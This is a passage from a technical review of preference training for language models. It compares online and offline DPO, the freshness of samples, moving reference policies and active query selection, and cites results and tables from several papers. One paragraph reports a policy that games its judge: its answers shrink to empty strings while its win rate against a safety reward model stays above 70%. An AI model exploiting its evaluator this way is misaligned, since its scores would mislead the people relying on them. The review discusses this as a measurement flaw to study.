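The loss function also matters. DPO doesn't use the ratio between learner and generator, so old samples can't produce the extreme weights that Huang and colleagues describe. That may be why semi-online DPO worked on math at 100 updates while uncorrected GRPO had trouble at 16, although the tasks and learning rates also differed. The number of updates is an ambiguous measure of age, because a sample ages both while the generator is writing it and while it waits in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* separates the two. The KL divergence between the generator and the learner would be easier to compare across setups.

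Most of the GRPO experiments also use programs to check answers. These programs stay equally accurate throughout training, but a reward model becomes less accurate, so a preference-training run can go wrong even if every sample is fresh.

### The reference model moves too

People can't label new samples at every update, so the practical question with human labels is how many times to stop and collect them. Xu and colleagues split a fixed label budget over different numbers of collection phases. They trained Gemma-2b, a small Google model, with 10,000 prompts per task and used an open reward model in place of human annotators. Their method, BPO, also changes the reference policy in the DPO loss to whichever policy generated the current data, whereas ordinary online DPO keeps the SFT policy as the reference throughout.

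| Data | Reference | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase (offline DPO) | SFT policy | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Two phases (BPO) | policy that wrote the data | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| Every update (online DPO) | SFT policy | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Every update (BPO) | policy that wrote the data | 89.5 | 93.5 |

The scores are win rates against human-written text or reference answers, averaged over three runs. One extra collection phase gave 47% of the full gain on summaries and 61% on helpfulness, without any more labels.

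Fresh data accounts for only part of the full gain, however. With the reference held fixed, fresh data added 5.2 points on summaries and 8.4 on helpfulness. Moving the reference then added another 12.3 and 2.9. So on summaries, most of the apparent benefit of online training came from changing the loss function.

BPO's advantage over online DPO comes from keeping the reference close to the policy that generated the data, not simply from having a better reference. When Xu and colleagues gave online DPO a fixed reference that they had already trained to a high standard, it still did clearly worse than BPO.

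The same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so this experiment can't detect over-optimization. A moving reference makes over-optimization more likely, because nothing then keeps the policy close to the SFT policy. Training was also less stable. A run with one set of adapter weights (small add-ons to the model) deteriorated quickly, so Xu and colleagues had to train five sets and merge them.

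BPO leaves one combination untested, a moving reference with old data, and *Humanline* comes close to testing it. *Humanline* compares training Llama3-8B-Instruct on an existing dataset of other models' responses with training it on fresh samples for the same prompts, scored by the same reward model. The online versions of DPO, GRPO and KTO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions.

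They then made two changes to the offline versions. After every update, or every few, they reset the reference to the policy as it stood one update earlier. They also clipped the ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, keeping it between 0.22 and 4.48. With both changes, training on old data from other models worked as well as training on fresh samples. Most of the improvement came from resetting the reference. With clipping alone, the policy was about as bad as with ordinary offline training.

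The online versions in this comparison already had a moving reference and the offline versions did not, so the original gap reflected both the moving reference and the fresh samples. A team that attributed the whole gap to fresh samples would use too much compute generating them. When both versions had a moving reference, fresh samples were only slightly better.

One likely reason is that DPO nearly stops learning from a pair once the values of $g_\theta$ for its two responses are far apart. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a difference of 50, the weight on that pair is below 1%. Resetting the reference brings the difference back to nearly zero, so DPO can keep learning from an old pair. *Humanline* offers a different explanation based on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. But its experiments didn't measure anyone's perception, and any method that limits the size of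 each step might work for reasons unrelated to perception.

The same treatment helped with the policy's own stale samples. On math, a GRPO policy that got new samples only every 64 updates matched the online policy's accuracy of about 59%. Resetting the reference at every update made this run collapse, but resetting it every 12 to 24 updates worked.

The researchers warn that their method can't make every dataset useful. They sorted the offline data by average log-probability per token under the starting model. Training on the lowest quarter, with values between −1.03 and −0.36, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The typical token in that quarter had a probability of 36% to 70%, so the model was less likely to write these responses, but they weren't absurd.

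### When the policy's own samples are the wrong ones

So far fresh samples have been at least as good as old ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, found models for which they are clearly worse. They ran two rounds of DPO and chose the source of the responses separately for each round. The responses came either from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from a range of other models, or from the policy at the start of the round. One reward model labelled both kinds, so the labels can't explain the differences in these length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

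| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Others' responses | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others' responses | Others' responses | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others' responses | Own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses | Others' responses | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own responses | Own responses | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

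Llama-3 always did better with its own responses than with other models' responses, and gained three times as many points from them in the first round. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, did slightly better with other models' responses every time, but its scores are so low that differences of a point may be noise.

Zephyr is the most instructive case because the measured value of fresh samples could be negative or large and positive, depending on the checkpoint. Starting from its SFT version, Zephyr gained 12.7 points from other models' responses and only 5.6 from its own. After that first round, it gained 3.0 points from other models' responses and 12.5 from its own. Two rounds on its own responses left it worse off than one round on other models' responses.

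Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely writes a good answer, so comparing its own answers teaches it little about what good ones look like, and it needs varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy already writes decent answers and gains most from high-quality comparisons among answers of that kind.

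They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. At the start, training on Llama's answers improved Zephyr by only 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own answers, so higher quality alone didn't help much. After a round on UltraFeedback, training on Llama's answers improved Zephyr by 8.6 points, far more than another round on UltraFeedback did.

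Zephyr's own answers still did better than Llama's in that second round, with length-corrected win rates of 33.3% and 29.3%, but the advantage disappears without the correction, when the two policies won 36.9% and 37.0% of comparisons. This is about the closest thing in the literature to a direct test of a policy's own samples against good samples from elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues also propose a quick test for which stage a policy has reached. The annotator compares the policy's own response to each prompt with those in the dataset. If the policy's responses win more than half the time, the policy should train on them. (A table caption in the paper defines the score as the dataset's win rate, but the algorithm and the results fit only the policy's.) The win rate at the start was 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2. Across these three models and two others, Qwen2.5-1.5B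 and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when its win rate was 0.58 but it still learned more from the dataset.

The rule is less reliable than this count suggests, because most of the cases come from weak models for which the answer was the same every time. It also failed badly once when Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC. Llama-3 scored 0.66 after a round of training on other models' responses, but a round on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

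### The quality of the preferred response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the source of the responses matters less than the quality of the preferred one. They started from an open 8-billion-parameter SFT model with a win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. For each UltraFeedback prompt they collected five responses from existing sources and ranked them with a reward model, then trained with different pairs:

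| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the preferred response raised the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by no more than 3. Widening the quality gap while keeping the preferred responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This complicates the case for acquisition functions that select for large gaps, since they may work mainly by selecting better preferred responses.

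Training on pairs of the second-worst and worst responses still doubled the model's win rate, from 12.7% to 25.8%. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the same kind of pair raised the win rate by only 2.5 points and made the model noticeably worse at following precise instructions.

Pan and colleagues also analyse a popular shortcut, in which the preferred responses are fixed, high-quality texts and only the rejected ones are fresh samples. This looks like online DPO but is nearly supervised fine-tuning. The gradient of the DPO loss is

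$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\{g_\theta(y_l) - g_\theta(y_w)\}\big)$$

When $\beta$ is small, $w$ is close to 1/2 for every pair. The policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ over its own samples is exactly zero. The term for the rejected responses therefore averages to zero, leaving half of $\beta$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones, plus a small term that keeps the policy near the reference.

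The experimental results are consistent with the algebra. The shortcut reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses. If a team uses this scheme and sees little benefit from fresh samples, that result is not evidence about online DPO proper, in which the preferred responses are fresh too. The approximation also becomes less accurate as training widens the gap between the responses, because $w$ then falls below 1/2.

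Pan and colleagues did find that small amounts of fresh rejected responses helped. When they mixed 10% on-policy data into a dataset with good preferred responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. With poor preferred responses, 10% added only 1.9 points. The 4.9-point gain is larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected responses, so it probably matters that a rejected response is a mistake the policy actually makes. They kept the share low because they expected heavy use of on-policy data to make training unstable, citing the Tülu 3 project among others. The Llama-3 results above show that a policy can also do very well when trained only on its own responses.

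### Why another model's data sometimes wins

Another model's responses could be more useful because they are better, because they include things the policy rarely writes, or because the policy is too weak to learn from its own. The experiments partly support each explanation, some more than others.

Response quality relative to the policy's own answers has the broadest support as an explanation. It predicts which source of responses works better in most of Sun and colleagues' cases, and Pan and colleagues' controlled pairs show that the preferred response's quality has a large effect. A weak starting policy is largely the same explanation, because when a policy's own answers lose to the dataset's, the dataset contains better preferred responses than the policy is likely to sample. This also explains why the advantage of outside data disappears as the policy improves.

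Quality can't be the only factor, because Zephyr initially learned more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from Llama's better answers. UltraFeedback's greater variety is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence comes from only one model and one pair of datasets, which may also differ in other ways, such as length and style.

Responses can be too unfamiliar for a model to learn much from them. *Humanline* did badly on the responses that were least probable under its starting model, and Tang and colleagues' small policies learned almost nothing from pairs written by a much stronger one. But Pan and colleagues' model learned a great deal from text it hadn't written. It was about ten times larger than Tang and colleagues' policies and was trained with DPO instead of IPO, and either difference could matter. The most useful outside responses are probably better than the policy's own but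 not so unfamiliar that it can't learn from them.

None of these studies separates a response's quality from its familiarity to the policy. One could do so by sampling many responses to each prompt from the policy and from another model, then choosing pairs from each so that the annotator's scores match across the two sets. Training the same checkpoint separately on each set, with the reference model treated identically, would show whether a policy gains anything from having written the responses itself.

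## What query selection adds when every candidate is fresh

Even when the current policy writes every candidate response, a team can choose which pairs to send to the annotator. Three teams report that choosing pairs well beats choosing them at random from fresh responses. The broadest comparison found no consistent gain, but it tested only one acquisition function, and that function relies on a criterion that one of the three teams had found to be worse than random selection.

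### Four ways to rank one pool

An acquisition function has to score candidates before anyone labels them, so it relies on what the policy can already compute. One simple score is the entropy of a prompt, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different answers:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are responses that the policy samples for prompt $x$. Muldrew and colleagues use eight samples and add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each, so ranking prompts by entropy partly ranks them by response length. A prompt with 200-token answers gets ten times the entropy of one with 20-token answers, even if the entropy per token is the same.

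Another score is the implicit reward margin. DPO treats $\beta g_\theta(y)$ as the reward of response $y$, so the policy's own estimate of the gap between two responses is

$$m = \beta\,\big|g_\theta(y_1) - g_\theta(y_2)\big|$$

At a margin of 2, the policy gives the response it ranks higher an 88% chance of winning. Muldrew and colleagues label the pairs with the widest margins, while *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) recommends labelling those with the narrowest.

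A third approach uses gradients. A margin determines only the weight on a pair in the DPO gradient, not the direction in which the pair moves the parameters. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, rank pairs by the difference between the two responses' gradients:

$$u = \sqrt{d^\top V^{-1} d}, \qquad d = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, g_\theta(y_1) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, g_\theta(y_2)$$

Each chosen pair adds $d\,d^\top$ to the matrix $V$, so the score $u$ is high when a label would move the parameters in a direction that earlier labels haven't covered. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the method computes the gradient only for a small set of adapter weights and compresses it to 8,192 numbers.

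Suppose a pool contains four pairs and the team can afford two labels. The numbers are invented, and each gradient difference has just two components, one for tone and one for explaining facts:

| Prompt | Entropy | Margin | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow | 80 | 2.0 | (1.1, 0) |
| Write a letter to comfort a friend | 140 | 0.2 | (1.2, 0) |
| What is the capital of France? | 5 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.2) |
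| Explain compound interest | 60 | 0.8 | (0, 1.0) |

The four rules each select a different pair. Entropy selects the letter and the presentation. The wide-margin rule selects the presentation and compound interest, while the narrow-margin rule selects the capital and the letter. If $V$ starts as the identity matrix, the gradient rule picks the letter first, with a score of 1.2. The first entry of $V$ then rises to $1 + 1.2^2 = 2.44$, so the presentation's score falls from 1.1 to $1.1/\sqrt{2.44} = 0.70$. The rule therefore picks compound interest second, since it still scores 1.0.

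The question about France shows a weakness of selecting pairs by narrow margin. The margin may be narrow because both answers are the same sentence in slightly different words, and the policy would learn almost nothing from a label on them. The gradient rule avoids such pairs because the two gradients nearly cancel.

Choosing a pair multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1 + u^2$, so the pair with the highest $u$ increases it the most. Statisticians call a set of measurements D-optimal if it makes this determinant as large as possible. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes D-optimal design as particularly popular among methods for choosing comparisons.

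### When a wide margin is worth a label

The case for wide margins depends on how often the policy's confident rankings are mistakes. Let $c = \sigma(m)$ be the policy's confidence in its ranking and $q$ the chance that the annotator agrees with it. The weight on the pair is $1-c$ if the annotator agrees and $c$ otherwise, so on average it is

$$q(1-c) + (1-q)c$$

At a margin of 0, the average weight is 0.5, whichever response the annotator chooses. At a margin of 2, it drops to 0.21 if the policy ranks 88% of pairs correctly and rises to 0.65 if it ranks only 30% correctly. If the policy is right half the time, the average weight is 0.5 at every margin. By this measure, wide-margin pairs are better choices than narrow-margin pairs only if the policy usually ranks the wide-margin pairs incorrectly.

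The average weight suggests that the better rule can change during training, although a label's value also depends on the gradients. Wide margins might help while the policy's rankings are poor and stop helping once the rankings improve.

If training starts from the reference policy, every $g_\theta$ is zero in the first batch, so all the margins are tied and neither margin rule can rank the pairs. Gradients already differ between pairs, so the gradient rule can still rank them.

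### Gains over random selection on fresh responses

Muldrew and colleagues tested their rules on two tasks. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model completed movie reviews so that they were positive, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts. For each batch, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 4,000 review prompts or 2,048 posts, and GPT-4 labelled the 128 top-ranked pairs. GPT-4 also judged the finished policies on 1,024 test prompts, comparing reviews with the initial model's and summaries with human-written ones. The win rates are averages over nine runs:

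| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Wide margin | Entropy, then wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

After the first 128 labels, the selection rules did about equally well, as expected when margins are tied. After that, selecting for wide margins beat random selection by 1 to 6 points. Its 6-point lead with 256 review labels is more than six standard errors, and its 4-point lead with 512 summary labels is nearly three. Selecting by entropy alone helped little.

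Query selection saves a worthwhile number of labels. On reviews, the combined rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768, a saving of a third. On summaries, selecting for wide margins did better with 384 labels than random selection did with 512.

The paper describes the random baseline in one place as equivalent to ordinary DPO, which would mean it used old responses. But in the experiments it is one of four acquisition settings in the same loop, so the latest policy presumably wrote its responses too. In that case freshness doesn't explain the difference. Each prompt supplied only one pair, so the active rules also chose the prompts, and the gain may come partly from better prompts.

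Yang and colleagues started with a stronger policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback and ran a round of offline DPO before selecting anything. This policy then wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt. PairRM, an open reward model, stood in for the annotator.

Yang and colleagues tested two choices separately: which of the 28 pairs from a prompt's eight responses to label, and which prompts to label when each has one pair. In both tests, selecting narrow margins worked better than random selection, and selecting wide margins worked worse. Extra sampling can't explain the first result, because the random control used the first two of the same eight responses. The paper plots win rates judged by both PairRM and GPT-4.

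The policy's accuracy on these pairs supports the calculation above. Within prompts, it agreed with PairRM on 63% of the widest-margin pairs and 55% of the narrowest, so confident mistakes weren't common enough to make wide-margin pairs worth selecting.

Yang and colleagues added prompts in order from the narrowest margin to the widest, and the win rate dropped significantly when they went from 15,000 pairs to all 20,000. They suggest that the policy overfits to pairs it already ranks with confidence. If so, a selective method can outperform training on the whole pool by leaving out harmful pairs, and testing whether it chose well requires comparing it with a random subset of equal size.

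They then ran three rounds, each with 5,000 labels and new responses from the latest policy. Random selection improved the policy for one or two rounds before the win rate fell, whereas narrow-margin selection kept improving it through all three. A single round on all 30,000 prompts did worse than the three rounds of narrow-margin selection. Yang and colleagues credit selection across prompts for the difference, but the three-round policy also learned from fresher responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

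Moving labels between rounds mattered much less. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 13.5% when the early rounds got more prompts, 13.1% when all rounds got the same number, and 12.1% when the late rounds got more. With PairRM as judge, the equal split did slightly better than the other two.

The case for selecting pairs with narrow margins may be weaker with human annotators, who may take longer to compare two nearly equal responses and choose almost at random. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every pair as equally expensive to label.

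They attribute the disagreement with Muldrew and colleagues to the starting point. The earlier experiments began without any preference training and used a few hundred labels, so the policy presumably ranked responses poorly. It may also have become overconfident, because each retraining made 50 or 70 passes over the same few hundred pairs. Muldrew and colleagues did find that their wide-margin rule picked many pairs that the policy had confidently ranked the wrong way round.

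### A rule that uses gradients

Lin and colleagues compared their gradient rule with random selection and with Muldrew and colleagues' rule. They trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarize Reddit posts and to answer questions at length. In each round, the latest policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and a reward model labelled 50 of them. The same reward model later scored the policy's answers to 100 prompts.

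The gradient rule generally produced higher rewards than random selection across models and tasks, but its lead varied. In one Llama-2 comparison, the methods were close by the last round. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models and noisier datasets, so the gradient rule's advantage may be smaller on a current frontier model.

The older rule did well with Gemma, but with Llama-2 it started well and then fell behind random selection. Lin and colleagues' explanation, similar to Yang and colleagues', is that wide margins expose mistakes early on but later mostly mark pairs the policy already ranks correctly. This can't account for the first batch, where all the margins are tied, so any advantage there must have come from ranking prompts by entropy or from chance.

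Lin and colleagues' theory supports the gradient rule only loosely. They prove that, for very wide, fully connected networks, $u$ bounds the error in the policy's estimate of the reward difference, up to a constant and a small remainder. They acknowledge that a step is missing for transformers, the architecture language models use.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different data and then trained both on three sets of preference pairs. The set that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst. A pair that is informative for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another, so this result supports computing scores from the policy being trained. The researchers also found that scaling every gradient to the same magnitude improved results on long answers but made little difference on summaries. The paper is inconsistent about whether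 unscaled gradients favour short or long responses, but either bias would let length influence what the annotator sees.

### Gains that come from fixed pools

Several other positive results come from pools that don't change as the policy learns. These results can show that selection makes good use of old responses, but not what it adds to fresh sampling, because a fresh pool may supply equally informative pairs without selection.

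*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a score like the gradient rule's, but with fixed features of each response instead of gradients. On movie reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% that this rule selected from a pool of 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The policy trained with a selected 10% won 60% of comparisons against the one trained with the random 40%.

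They also got a 60% win rate over random selection on Anthropic's dialogues, but they had built that pool to make selection matter. More than half of its 8,000 pairs had nearly equal scores, and only 1,000 had a clear winner. The fixed pool also affects Lin and colleagues' comparison. They ran this method in its original form, without new responses, while their own rule chose from fresh ones, so their rule's lead over this baseline combines the effects of fresh responses and selection.

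*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes BAL-PM, which selects pairs that the preference model is unsure about while keeping the chosen prompts diverse. Its tests use existing comparisons of Reddit and news summaries, so any reduction in the labels needed is for fitting a preference model to old responses.

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the DPO objective as linear in the network's last layer, which reduces the computation needed. Their offline version selects from a fixed pool of existing feedback. Their online version selects as labels come in, but the candidates aren't necessarily fresh, since a team can buy labels in batches for responses that the SFT policy generated months earlier.

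*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) reports that its method, ADPO, outperforms ordinary DPO with half as many human labels. This comparison can't show that the chosen half was better than a random half. A random half might be harder to beat than the full dataset, since Yang and colleagues' policy got worse when they added the last quarter of the labels.

### A direct test against random selection

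*Random Is Hard to Beat* is the most direct test of what selection adds to fresh samples, because both arms used the current policy's responses and differed only in how they selected pairs. The active arm used Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which selects first by entropy and then for wide margins, while the other arm selected pairs at random.

The researchers trained four models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The annotator was DeBERTa (an older and weaker reward model), Skywork (a strong one), Beaver (one trained for safety) or a member of the GPT-5 family. They tested 27 combinations of task, policy and annotator, with three runs per arm. Each run made 625 updates on batches of 64 pairs. If "four updates per sample" means that the researchers used each label four times, each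 run used about 10,000 labels, far more than the 768 in the earlier study.

The paper is inconsistent about whether both arms generated the same number of candidates. Unequal numbers would affect the compute used but shouldn't bias the win rates, because a random pair from a large set of independent samples is no different from two samples drawn directly.

The table shows selected results. Win rates are against the SFT policy, and the accuracy columns show the average change on standard benchmarks, in percentage points. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

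| Task and annotator | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3 ± 1.3 | 64.3 ± 2.3 | +0.56 ± 0.68 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |
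| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 ± 22.4 | 61.5 ± 7.0 | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and active selection in the other 10. The median difference was 1.6 points in favour of random selection, which fits the paper's summary that active selection gives negligible improvements.

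That summary overstates the rule's performance when the annotator was a GPT-5 model. Random selection won all six of those comparisons, by 3.4 to 18.7 points. With GPT-5 itself, the actively trained policy won 49.0% of comparisons with the SFT policy, so the judge detected no improvement from training. Random pairs gave 54.7% with the same budget. These runs were fairly consistent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

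On harmlessness, the actively trained policies did better on the benchmarks under GPT-5-mini even though their win rates were lower. Perhaps these policies had moved less from the SFT policy. Comparing the two arms at equal KL divergence would test that.

Another weakness of all the win rates is that the same annotator labelled the pairs and judged the results. (One passage in the paper mentions a separate judge, but the descriptions of the experiments don't support this.) A policy can therefore score well by exploiting the annotator's errors. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the policy's answers shrank from about 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty answer is harmless, so a safety model may well score it above a risky one.

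Both arms share this weakness, but it doesn't necessarily cancel out. If one way of choosing pairs exposes more of the judge's mistakes, it will look better than it is. Judging the saved policies again with an independent model would show how much of each difference remains.

### Does selection prevent collapse?

The researchers suggest that active selection may help in one area, harmlessness, where random selection sometimes led to a severe loss of benchmark accuracy and active selection didn't. They propose that active selection filters out the pairs that cause a collapse and so reduces the variance between runs.

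The standard deviations allow a rough count of the collapsed runs. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, the mean change is −9.55 and the standard deviation is 15.90, as would happen if two runs barely changed and one lost about 28 points. Eight other cells have the same pattern. By this estimate, 6 of the 81 random runs and 3 of the 81 active runs collapsed.

That difference is too small to support the claim, and the results differ by task. On harmlessness, three random runs collapsed and no active runs did. On UltraFeedback, three runs of each type collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa is a direct counterexample, since all its random runs were stable while active selection lost an average of 9.42 points. With Skywork on the same task, both arms collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B. The paper's abstract is more cautious than its discussion and states that active selection doesn't reduce variance significantly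 better than random sampling.

A collapse also distorts the average win rate. Active selection's largest leads, of 18 to 23 points, all come from settings where one random run seems to have collapsed. Its largest deficit, 37 points, comes from the setting where one active run seems to have collapsed. With three runs per arm, a single collapse can decide which method appears to win, so a fair test of stability would need many more runs of the few settings prone to collapse.

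### Is the fresh pool the reason?

The paper attributes the success of random selection to the rich candidate pool. If the current policy already generates relevant and varied responses, almost any pair is informative, and careful selection adds little. The paper also argues that modern models learn so much in pretraining that preference training only has to adjust their style.

The paper presents the first idea as a hypothesis in its results but more like a finding in its conclusion. The experiment can't confirm it, because no arm used a frozen generator. If the fresh pool makes selection redundant, the same rule should beat random selection on responses from the SFT policy. If it loses there too, the problem is the rule itself.

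Existing results partly support the rule. Yang and colleagues also used fresh responses, and their 8-billion-parameter policy was larger than any in this experiment, yet selecting for narrow margins beat random selection. So selection can help even with a fresh pool and a well-pretrained model. Yang and colleagues also found that selecting for wide margins did worse than random selection, as it did in all six comparisons with GPT-5 annotators.

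The rule had worked for Muldrew and colleagues, who also used fresh responses, but their policies were smaller and trained on no more than 768 labels. A policy trained on thousands of labels should be right more often about the pairs it ranks with confidence, so wide margins would identify pairs it already ranks correctly. This explanation fits all four studies but is untested. Comparing wide margins, narrow margins and random selection at several label budgets, with one policy and one annotator, would test it without a frozen generator.

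The entropy step could also be a problem because it limits the labels to high-entropy prompts, which may be the ones with long answers, while random selection covers the whole range of prompts. Testing each step separately would show whether one of them causes most of the harm. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one active rule and that diversity-based methods may behave differently.

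### One rare prompt

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a policy with an error that doesn't shrink. This seems to contradict the finding that random selection is hard to beat. Their proof uses a small example with $N$ prompts, two possible responses to each, and a reward that is a weighted sum of two features.

Let $z$ be the better response's features minus the worse response's. For $N-1$ common prompts, $z = (1, 0)$, and for one rare prompt, $z = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true reward weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for some $\alpha > 0$, so the better response's true reward is higher by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

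Suppose the random sample misses the rare prompt and the annotator always picks the better response. The labels then give information only about the first feature. The best fit with weights of the right overall size is $(\alpha, 0)$, which ranks the responses correctly on every common prompt. On the rare prompt it predicts a difference of $-\alpha/2$, so the policy picks the wrong response and loses $\alpha/2$ in reward.

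Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, so the annotator picks the worse response with probability $1/N$. With $T$ labels, the whole scenario then has a probability of at least $1 - 2T/N$. For 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the chance of losing about 9.2 in reward on the rare prompt is at least 90%.

The theorem and the experiment are compatible because Das and colleagues define the error as the loss on the worst prompt, whereas a win rate averages over test prompts. In the example, a loss of 9.2 on one prompt in 10,000 lowers the average reward by less than 0.001. A test set of ordinary size would probably not include the rare prompt.

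The proof also applies only when there are far fewer labels than prompts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used 10,000 examples per task and apparently about as many labels, so random selection would have reached most of the prompts. In the example, the rare prompt also has a feature that no common prompt reveals. But a language model shares most of what it learns across prompts, so labels on ordinary questions probably teach it something about unusual ones.

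For their own selection rule, Das and colleagues prove that the worst-case error shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ grows as the labels become more predictable. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 2,000 features and 10,000 labels, $d/\sqrt{T}$ is already 20 before $\kappa$ makes it larger.

The theorem also does not favour every kind of active selection. After a few labels on common prompts, the fitted weights in the example are $(\alpha, 0)$, which give a margin of $\alpha$ on a common prompt and $\alpha/2$ on the rare one. Wide-margin selection would keep labelling common prompts and make the same mistake as random selection. Narrow-margin selection would pick the rare prompt next. Selection by Das and colleagues' score would also pick it, because no earlier label covers the prompt's second feature.

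A team that selects queries to protect against failures on unusual prompts needs a rule that favors prompts the earlier labels don't cover. It also needs a separate test set of unusual prompts, because even a successful rule would barely change the average win rate.

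## What exploration guided by reward uncertainty adds

A narrow margin can mean that two responses are equally good, or that the model was not trained on labels for similar responses. A new label is much more informative in the second case, and measuring reward uncertainty distinguishes the two cases. The strongest results for active selection come from methods that measure this uncertainty, although most of them also change several other things.

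### Three heads, four answers

A reward model has a large network that turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final part, called the reward head, that turns the embedding into a score. An ensemble attaches several heads to the same network, starts each from different random weights, and trains them all on the same labels. After training, the heads give similar scores to responses like the labelled ones, but their scores for other responses still depend heavily on the starting weights and so differ. The spread of the scores is an estimate of reward uncertainty, and it takes little extra compute because the heads are tiny compared with the network they share.

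Suppose three heads score four answers to the nervous speaker (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply with one practice run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four practical tips | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Joke about stage fright | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Brisk reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |

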